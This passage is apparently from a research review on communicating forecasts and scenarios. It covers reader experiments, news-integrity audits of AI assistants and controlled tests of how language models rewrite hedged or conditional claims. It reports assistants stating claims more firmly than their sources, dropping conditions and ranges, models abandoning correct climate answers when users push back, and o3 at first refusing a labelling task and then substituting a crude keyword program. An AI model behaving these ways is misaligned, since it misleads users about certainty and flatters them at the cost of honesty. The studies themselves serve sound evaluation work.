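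At first, people who saw the point forecast stayed slightly closer to the bank's numbers. After the forecast missed, people's predictions moved away from the bank's, especially when inflation had moved further from its target. Fan charts substantially reduced this loss of confidence. People who saw them also learned to expect more realistic amounts of uncertainty, and the 90% fan helped more with this than the 70% fan.

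The imaginary central bank's forecasts were the best possible given the information available, and its 90% fan contained 90% of simulated outcomes. A real bank whose intervals are too narrow would presumably get less protection from publishing them.

These results seem to conflict with Savelli and Joslyn's in two ways, the first of which concerns pictures. Drawing the interval caused over a third of weather users to misread it, but people picked out the most likely value from a fan chart about as well as from a point forecast. Inflation has no equivalent of a daily high and low, so readers had no familiar range to mistake the fan chart for. McMahon and colleagues also didn't test a version with only words and numbers, which worked best for the weather.

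The findings also conflict on what people assume when they see only a point forecast. Users of weather forecasts expected a wider range of outcomes than the real interval, whereas the public was overconfident about inflation. Much of the difference is probably because people often see weather forecasts fail, but few keep track of inflation forecasts. If so, leaving out the range does the most harm on subjects where readers have no experience of how often forecasts miss.

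Taylor cites McMahon and colleagues in defence of the fan chart, and argues that scenarios cannot anchor expectations in the way that a central forecast can. The experiment doesn't test that second claim, because it left scenarios out. This is a pity, since BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) reports that central banks are increasingly using them to complement fan charts. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is an organization owned by central banks.)

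### Why a detailed story seems likely

A scenario usually comes with a story about how the outcome would happen, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. A second experiment, on a college football team's coming season, had a similar result.

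In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested. They also told some residents of Tempe, Arizona, about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. The residents chose whether to subscribe, so this result may be better evidence about persuasion than about probability.

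The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. If that is right, trying to imagine something that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found both effects with an invented disease. People who imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when the symptoms were vague. Reading a vivid scenario should therefore add more to its credibility than reading an abstract one would, whatever the actual chances of either.

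Detail adds to the problem. The probability of two events both happening can never be higher than the probability of either one:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

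An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains a suspension. But the invasion gives a reason for the suspension. Without a reason, a suspension is hard to imagine, and people don't search through all the other ways it could happen. Each further step in a causal story can make the ending easier to believe while making the whole story less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is only about 33%.

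Critics have argued that people in such experiments misunderstand the question, which may explain part of the effect but not all of it. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, participants judged that Linda, a former student activist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% still made the mistake, compared with 85% in another version. Misunderstanding is an even weaker explanation for the analysts' answers, since neither group saw the other's question.

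It is unlikely that many of the analysts made the different mistake of estimating the chance of a suspension if the Soviet Union invaded. This is a reasonable way to read a scenario, but it makes for a bad forecast because it ignores the chance of the invasion. Analysts who read the question this way should have given an answer far higher than 0.47%.

People more easily see that a group can't be smaller than one of its subgroups when they are asked for numbers of people instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did.

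### Scenarios tested directly

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct comparison of scenarios with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals and a very uncertain future. They used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as best-estimate probabilities or as alternative scenarios. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

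That supports an argument Lempert had made for years before co-writing the study, that scenarios help people find where a plan fails. The study doesn't show whether people mistake scenarios for predictions, because Gong and colleagues measured the quality of decisions. Someone could choose a cautious strategy because they understood that the worst case was only one possibility or because they expected it to happen.

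Showing people more than one scenario may help discourage them from treating any one as the forecast, but it can also change how they interpret each one. In two experiments, people forecast product demand or a stock index assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario held. The opposite scenario should not have affected their forecasts, but people who had also seen it gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. An assistant that presents a best case beside a worst case may therefore make each look more extreme than it would alone, though showing both is probably still better than leaving one out.

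None of these experiments tested whether people who read a scenario think its authors expect it to happen, which is the question RCP8.5 raised. The closest is *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire and colleagues, 2025), in which people in a scenario-planning exercise were asked for values that were either "extreme, yet still probable" or "extreme, yet still plausible". The two instructions produced similar answers. Scenario authors rely on the difference between "probable" and "plausible" when they call a scenario plausible but give it no probability, and many readers may miss that difference unless a summary points it out.

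## Audits of AI assistants in everyday use

The experiments on readers used wording that researchers wrote, while audits check what assistants write in reply to ordinary questions. One of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found a significant problem in 45% of answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. The grading had no category for a dropped condition, range or probability, so the study can't show how often assistants turn scenarios into forecasts, but a few of its examples come close to that error.

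### How journalists graded the answers

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

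Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They also graded 353 answers to optional local questions, which the main results don't include. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The table shows the share of answers with a significant issue.

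| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

The EBU's headline figure for accuracy problems is 20%, which is higher than the figure in the table because it includes misquotations as well as factual errors. 81% of answers had some kind of problem, including minor ones.

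Gemini had by far the highest rate of significant issues but the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Most of its problems were with sourcing. 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and many credited a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request for a particular broadcaster's sources, which most users wouldn't make. The overall figure of 45% includes sourcing problems like these, so it isn't the chance that an answer is false. Without Gemini, it falls to about 34%.

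The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53%. Some of this variation probably reflects how strictly journalists graded. Project teams checked that every significant issue had clear evidence, which would remove false alarms but not catch problems that a journalist had missed. A dropped hedge is easy to miss because the sentence still reads well without it.

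The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because the EBU (2025) and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and digital services. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison fairer, but journalists could still have been too strict with all four.

### Over-confident answers

The report has a chapter on over-confidence but gives no rate for it, because journalists didn't grade it separately. The closest figure is the refusal rate: the assistants declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini, like the other assistants, filled gaps with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

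In one of the chapter's examples, ChatGPT said in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation was a "turning point in French politics". Another example involves two NASA astronauts who had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

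These are mainly failures of model confidence, since neither answer states a source's claim more firmly than the source did. Elsewhere, the report gives examples of overstated certainty. Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one.

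### Missing context and the Myanmar estimate

Copilot did worst on context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers, which is plausible, but Copilot differed from the other assistants in other ways too.

An AI assistant can distort a statistic by omitting one detail. Asked about climate change, ChatGPT said that it had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 of them, and it found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. The true share was 86% of the events studied, but ChatGPT's wording implied 11%.

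The closest case to an assistant overstating a forecast's certainty concerns the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar. Soon after the earthquake, the United States Geological Survey published a computer model's estimate of the death toll. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE explained that the model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini answered that the toll "could exceed 10,000" but gave no probability. Perplexity gave the Italian broadcaster Rai the range and added that "these figures have not been officially confirmed".

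Gemini kept a hedge by writing "could", but the word fits a 5% chance as well as a 35% one. Perplexity's wording is worse because it makes a model's estimate sound like a provisional count. A reader would probably assume the true figure lay inside the range, although the model gave only a 35% chance of that.

The assistants also gave out-of-date forecasts. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, includes a June 2025 answer in which Copilot said that the NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February", though they were already back. In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT each gave an answer that described Donald Trump's re-election as something that might happen.

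Neither the EBU study's report nor its toolkit describes an assistant restating a published scenario as a prediction, the mistake people made with RCP8.5. The USGS estimate comes closest, but it was about an earthquake that had already happened and didn't depend on a hypothetical condition.

### Why the rate and the cause remain unknown

The lack of an example doesn't show that the error is rare. The toolkit lists 38 ways answers fail, including an "over-confident tone", but has no separate entry for a missing condition or a range reduced to one number. A journalist who noticed such an error could have recorded it under context or accuracy, or as a minor issue, so the 14% for context is neither an estimate of how often these errors happen nor an upper limit.

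The choice of questions matters even more, because most of the questions quoted in the report were about current events, and few would lead an assistant to a projection. Suppose 80 of the 2,709 answers drew on a projection, and the assistants overstated the certainty of half of those projections. Those 40 answers would be less than 2% of the total, even though the error rate on projections would be 50%. An audit would need many questions about energy outlooks, climate scenarios or economic forecasts to measure that rate.

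An audit of finished answers also can't easily show what caused an error. In the Myanmar case, the assistants may have dropped the 35% themselves or relied on news articles that had already left it out. An assistant that repeated LBC's headline about 250,000 predicted deaths would match its source but still omit the condition in Report 9. The EBU report cites OpenAI research suggesting that training rewards models for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. This might help explain why refusals were so rare, but the audit didn't test it. In laboratory studies, researchers can give a model a known document and check what it changes.

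### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC had run a similar audit alone, using answers from December 2024. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reported that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors. Press Gazette quoted Deborah Turness, then the head of BBC News, as saying that assistants "do not make a distinction between current and archive material".

The EBU report compares that audit with the BBC's part of the 2025 study. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues.

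| Type of issue | First round (362 answers) | Second round (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

Treating the answers as independent random samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 percentage points for the overall fall. For accuracy, the interval runs from a 1-point rise to a 13-point fall, so that improvement could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is greater because many answers in each round were to the same questions.

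The two rounds differed in other ways. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made improvement harder. But the EBU had to choose most of the second round's questions further ahead, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Gemini accounted for much of the improvement in context. The share of its answers with significant context issues fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's stayed at about 24%.

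### Audits of newer assistants

ChatGPT used GPT-4o during the EBU's test, but GPT-5 had replaced it as the default by the time the report came out. The EBU said at the time that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results and reported that 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey now used chatbots for news.

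In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. They drew the questions from BBC articles published the same day, in six languages. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and three others scored above 90%. When the team removed the answer options in a smaller test, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points.

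Over 70% of the errors happened because a chatbot failed to find relevant material or relied on a different source from the one the question was based on. Chatbots that found the right article almost always picked the right answer. This is encouraging for exact facts such as names, dates and amounts, but it provides little evidence about hedges, because a chatbot can pick the right number from a list without showing whether it would include the range or condition in a written answer.

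One error did involve a range. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. The chatbot found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The study treats this as a problem with finding the right source, but the answer also reduced a range to its lower end. The multiple-choice format may have kept the chatbot from giving both numbers.

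The team also added a small false detail to some questions. Four leading models scored between 19% and 70% on these, compared with 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. A question such as "Why did the UN's RCP8.5 forecast fail?" also contains a false premise, since RCP8.5 was never a forecast. The study didn't test questions of that kind, but the result suggests that a user who has misread a scenario may get an answer that repeats the mistake.

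AI assistants may abandon a correct answer when a user argues with it. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, and University College London. All 15 models did this with accurate answers about climate change. Accuracy on policy analysis questions was as low as 33.8%.

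Several other audits in 2026 examined false claims or factual errors. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that six chatbots were more likely than four search engines to challenge foreign propaganda. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Comparing these rates with each other or with the EBU's 45% would not show whether chatbots have improved, because each audit used its own questions and definition of failure.

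The audit that comes closest to checking for missing conditions is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but when rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere. An assistant should state where a rule applies, just as it should state which scenario a projection depends on.

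Full Fact also assesses whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, but as part of a broader transparency criterion that includes citing good sources, admitting limitations and separating fact from opinion. A chatbot could therefore improve its transparency score by adding links while still leaving out ranges and conditions. Full Fact plans to publish more assessments over the next year, which would be much more informative about forecasts if uncertainty had its own score.

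## Controlled tests of how models rewrite uncertain statements

In controlled tests, researchers compare a model's summary or paraphrase with the text they gave it, so they can separate the model's own changes from errors in the source. Most models tested made claims broader or more certain more often than they weakened them. But the tests mainly cover hedges in science and medicine, and none measured whether a model keeps the assumptions behind a scenario.

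### Broader claims in science summaries

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles. The researchers checked each text for three kinds of broad conclusion.

| Change | Source | Model's summary |
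|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to everyone | Patients in a trial had more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one type of irregular heartbeat | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| From a finding to a recommendation | The results support a Mediterranean diet for heart patients | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

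Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The next table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
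| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The paper's headline result is that the three worst models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Those percentages come from subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already broad, which lowers DeepSeek's figure from 46 to 26 and LLaMA's from 93 to 73.

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Across the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 3.26. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

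Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarized the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts'. The difference in percentages is less than 4.85-fold. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' would have. Models might compare better with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate than these experts did.

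The Claude models did best, and the paper recommends them for summarizing science because their summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts. That is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 broad summaries of the medical abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, and the paper counts its summaries as significantly broader than the abstracts.

The study measures changes in how widely a claim applies, which can happen without any change in how certain it sounds. Many of the broad conclusions kept a hedge such as "may" or "suggests". The researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified these conclusions, and in some cases it may have.

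### Hedges in clinical notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested certainty more directly. They used a rule-based program to extract 9,184 pairs from 1,200 hospital notes and pathology reports. Each pair contains a medical claim (the target) and the words that show how certain it is (the cue). In "possible pneumonia", the target is "pneumonia" and the cue is "possible". The program sorted the cues into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, impossible to determine, and mentioned only as something to check.

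Three models then summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for a patient. Du and colleagues scored the results with five metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Target retained rate | Share of all the source's targets that appear in the output |
| Uncertainty retained rate | Share of retained targets that keep the same level of uncertainty |
| Certainty assertion rate | Share of retained targets that lose their cue and become definite statements |
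| Partial certainty rate | Share of retained targets that become more certain but not definite |
| Over-hedging rate | Share of retained targets that become less certain |

Each model ran once with a plain prompt and once with a guarded prompt, which included the instruction "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

| Model and task | Kept the level, plain | Kept the level, guarded | Made definite, plain | Made definite, guarded |
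|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinician summary | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, clinician summary | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b, clinician summary | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |

With the plain prompt, models removed the uncertainty from about two in five of the claims they kept and over-hedged only 1% to 2%. The patient versions were worse than the clinician summaries, which is worrying because patients are less able to notice when a diagnosis sounds too firm.

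These percentages exclude targets that the rewrites omitted. In its plain patient versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 retained 33% of the targets, and 34% of those kept their level, so about 11% of the source's pairs were preserved. A short summary has to omit some claims, and omitting a claim is usually less misleading than stating it as definite.

The exact rates should be read with some caution. When two authors checked a sample of the extracted pairs, 82% were correct, so even a perfect rewrite might not score 100%. About 35% of the pairs are negations such as "no pneumonia", which aren't hedges. "Possible" appears in the cue lists for two different levels. The paper explains how the researchers found each target in the output, but not how they decided its new level. If they searched for the same cues, a patient version saying "there's a chance you have pneumonia" could count as definite. The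 four rates for retained targets add up to only 84% to 93%, and the paper doesn't explain the rest.

None of these problems would obviously make models look 20 times more likely to remove uncertainty than to add it, so the finding that models remove it more often is more reliable than the ratio itself.

### Do newer models do better?

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, but the newest models they tested date from early 2025. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested later models. Five models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers or rewrote them as news, and paraphrased or simplified sentences from radiology reports. A separate model then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original.

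Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, and in up to 75% when writing news versions. The judge also found a difference in certainty in 24% of the news sentences that people had written about the same findings, though those writers had different goals and often more context.

Belem and colleagues then tried larger models on two of the tasks.

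| Model | News version more certain | News version less certain | Radiology paraphrase more certain | Radiology paraphrase less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims twice as often as it strengthened them, but did the reverse with radiology reports. Testing a model on one kind of text is therefore a poor way to predict how it will handle another. Larger models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on news than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 altered more sentences than GPT-5.4-mini on both tasks. These experiments don't cover the stronger models that developers have released since.

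The errors can also build up over repeated rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences five times, each time starting from the previous output. The share of sentences that had become more certain was 20% after one round and 40% after five. When an assistant summarizes an AI-written article about a report, the report's claims are being rewritten for the second time.

### Why asking for accuracy and asking for hedges had different effects

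Peters and Chin-Yee told six models to avoid inaccuracies, and five of them wrote broad summaries more often. Models kept more hedges when Du and colleagues told them not to make hedged statements definite. The most likely explanation is that the second instruction specified the error. A model can delete "possible" or "in this trial" without adding anything that looks false, so a general request for accuracy doesn't specifically tell it to keep those words.

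Belem and colleagues tested both kinds of instruction on the same scientific sentences, adding one kind at a time. The table shows the average for the five models' paraphrases.

| Instructions in the prompt | Paraphrases made more certain | Increases for every decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase only | 26.7% | 1.4 |
| Also keep the meaning | 25.8% | 1.4 |
| Also add nothing unsupported | 24.6% | 1.4 |
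| Also keep the certainty | 19.4% | 1.0 |

Only the last instruction removed the bias towards certainty. Even with it, 40% of the paraphrases expressed more or less certainty than the source, down from 51% with no extra instructions. An average would hide most of these errors because those in opposite directions cancel out.

General instructions helped slightly in this experiment, so it doesn't explain why asking for accuracy made summaries worse in the earlier study. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but haven't tested, that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. The accuracy prompt may instead have produced longer summaries, which were more likely to be counted as broad because a single broad conclusion was enough. The effect also depended heavily on the model. The number of broad summaries almost doubled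 for DeepSeek and fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The sentence about hedges does not account for all of the improvement that Du and colleagues found. Their guarded prompt also included instructions to use only the source and keep its level of detail, which led models to retain more of the targets.

The evidence on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also conflicts, so lowering it is not a dependable remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased changes in certainty, mostly upwards. Du and colleagues used 0 throughout and still found that models removed many hedges.

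### Why models drop hedges they can recognize

Du and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the uncertainty of one claim in each of 500 short extracts. It got 78% right. It was best at recognizing that a condition was absent and worst at recognizing "possible", which it often confused with neighbouring levels. But when rewriting text with plain prompts, it had kept the correct level for only 39% to 46% of the claims it retained.

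In the classification task, models received one claim and definitions of the five levels, and only had to identify the claim's level and the words that signalled it. In the rewriting task, they had to produce a concise summary or plain-language version of a document that typically had over 500 words and several hedged claims. Removing a hedge makes a sentence shorter and plainer, which helps meet those instructions.

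The guarded prompt's results support this explanation. The prompt raised Gemini's score on clinician summaries from 46% to 63% without teaching the model anything new about hedges, so part of the problem must be that models give hedges too little weight when they write. Classification errors probably explain some of the rest.

The reason models give hedges so little weight is less clear. They may have learned this from science journalism, which often drops hedges. People who rate answers during training may also prefer confident ones. Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse unquantified claims because they treat such claims as more credible than they are. Belem and colleagues tested a related idea, that models strengthen claims they agree with, and found almost no correlation between a model's agreement with a claim and the change in the claim's certainty.

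### Turning probabilities into words

Assistants also have to describe numbers in words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as a catastrophic flood. The models chose one of seven terms for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty of the estimate, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

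The researchers scored whether stronger terms went with higher numbers. A model lost points if it used "likely" for a lower probability than "unlikely", or if it never used some of the terms. A perfect score was 1.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always chose the same term when given the same numbers. Its choices were close to the meanings that the IPCC and other experts give these terms, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Most other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood.

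For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Giving them the key statistics directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

The 0.37 partly reflects how the researchers defined uncertainty. They ranked the lists by a parameter that works roughly like the number of past cases behind an estimate. But the spread of the estimates also depends on how close the probability is to 0 or 1. The standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points with 50 cases and a probability near 95%, and about 4 with 150 cases and a probability near 55%. A model that called the first estimate more certain would lose points even though that estimate has the narrower spread. When the researchers scored the answers by spread instead, GPT-5.4's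 score rose to 0.57.

The test also lacked an agreed standard for terms like "highly uncertain". The standard deviations ran only from about 0.7 to 7 percentage points, so a model that used "somewhat certain" for all of them wasn't clearly wrong. The likelihood result is more informative because the IPCC's terms have published definitions.

Other researchers have tested the reverse task, turning words into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models rank probability words much as people do but assign them higher probabilities, and that using a larger model doesn't reliably fix this. An assistant can avoid both conversions by keeping the source's number or term.

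### Guessing the IPCC's confidence labels

Many IPCC statements end with a confidence label, such as "medium confidence". Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to label each one low, medium, high or very high.

| Who or what guessed | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
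| Three educated non-experts | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89% |

Nearly all the models guessed too high on average, especially for statements the IPCC had given low or medium confidence. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 42% to 45% with a little reasoning, fell to 36% with more, and returned to 42% with the maximum.

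Lacombe and colleagues attribute the success of web search to better access to evidence. A simpler explanation is that the IPCC's reports are online, so a search could find the original sentence with its label. In either case, an assistant should look up the label instead of estimating it from the sentence.

OpenAI's o3 model at first refused to label all 300 statements, then wrote a short program to do it. The program gave "high" confidence to sentences containing "very likely" and "low" to those containing "unlikely". These rules confuse confidence with likelihood, but the program still labeled 41% of the statements correctly, more than the non-experts did.

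These results show how well models can guess a missing label, but not whether they would keep a label that was in the text they were summarizing, as readers of a summary need them to.

### Do the findings apply to conditions and scenario ranges?

Of these errors, the broad claims in science summaries most closely resemble a dropped condition. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, worked better than a placebo at two specific weekly doses over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. That claim omits the doses and the 26-week period, which limit the finding much as a scenario's assumptions limit a projection.

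In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models shorten 300 sections of companies' quarterly filings to about 4% of their length. Facts that put the main results in context, such as caveats, comparisons and qualifiers about the future, fell from 25% of all facts in the filings to 9% in the summaries. Two other models then judged whether each company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral. Their judgements based on GPT-5.4-mini's summaries differed from those based on the full text in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7% when they read the full text again.

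Adding back the missing context restored the original judgement in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of other facts were added. A prompt that asked for the context behind each point reduced the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%. The readers were models, not investors. The study also grouped conditions with other kinds of context, so it did not measure how often conditions alone were dropped.

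Models might drop conditions more often than hedges. In "possible pneumonia", the hedge is next to the claim it qualifies, but a report may state its assumptions once and then give 20 pages of results. However, a condition such as "if the data centre opens" contains specific information, so a model might be more likely to keep it than a single cautious word. Without a direct test, the rates at which models drop hedges can't be used as estimates for conditions.

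An instruction to preserve hedges may not preserve conditions either. "Under SSP5-8.5, warming reaches 4.4°C" contains no hedge, so a model following the instruction could still rewrite it as "warming could reach 4.4°C", which sounds more cautious but omits the emissions scenario the figure depends on. By the metrics in these studies, that might even count as over-hedging. Similarly, a summary could keep both ends of a scenario range but present it as a prediction interval.

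In *EpiNarrate*, Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026) tested models on real scenarios by having them write reports on Covid projections that varied with assumptions such as vaccination policy. They found that simply prompting a model often produced inconsistencies and omissions, and built a system that calculates valid comparisons between scenarios before a model writes the text. They judged the reports on correct numbers, broad coverage and interesting findings. They did not separately score whether reports stated the assumptions behind each number, so a report could give the correct number of projected deaths, omit the vaccination policy behind it and still pass the test for correctness.

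## What a faithful summary should say

An assistant can follow an instruction to keep hedges and still drop a scenario's assumptions, so it needs a fuller rule. Scientific bodies, governments, broadcasters and AI companies have all published advice on uncertainty, but most of it is about expressing one's own uncertainty, and very little covers how to restate someone else's scenario.

### What existing guidance covers

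The IPCC's 2010 note to its authors is close to the guidance an assistant needs, because it treats a finding and its condition separately. But it is written for the scientists who make the findings, and an assistant usually starts from a finished report.

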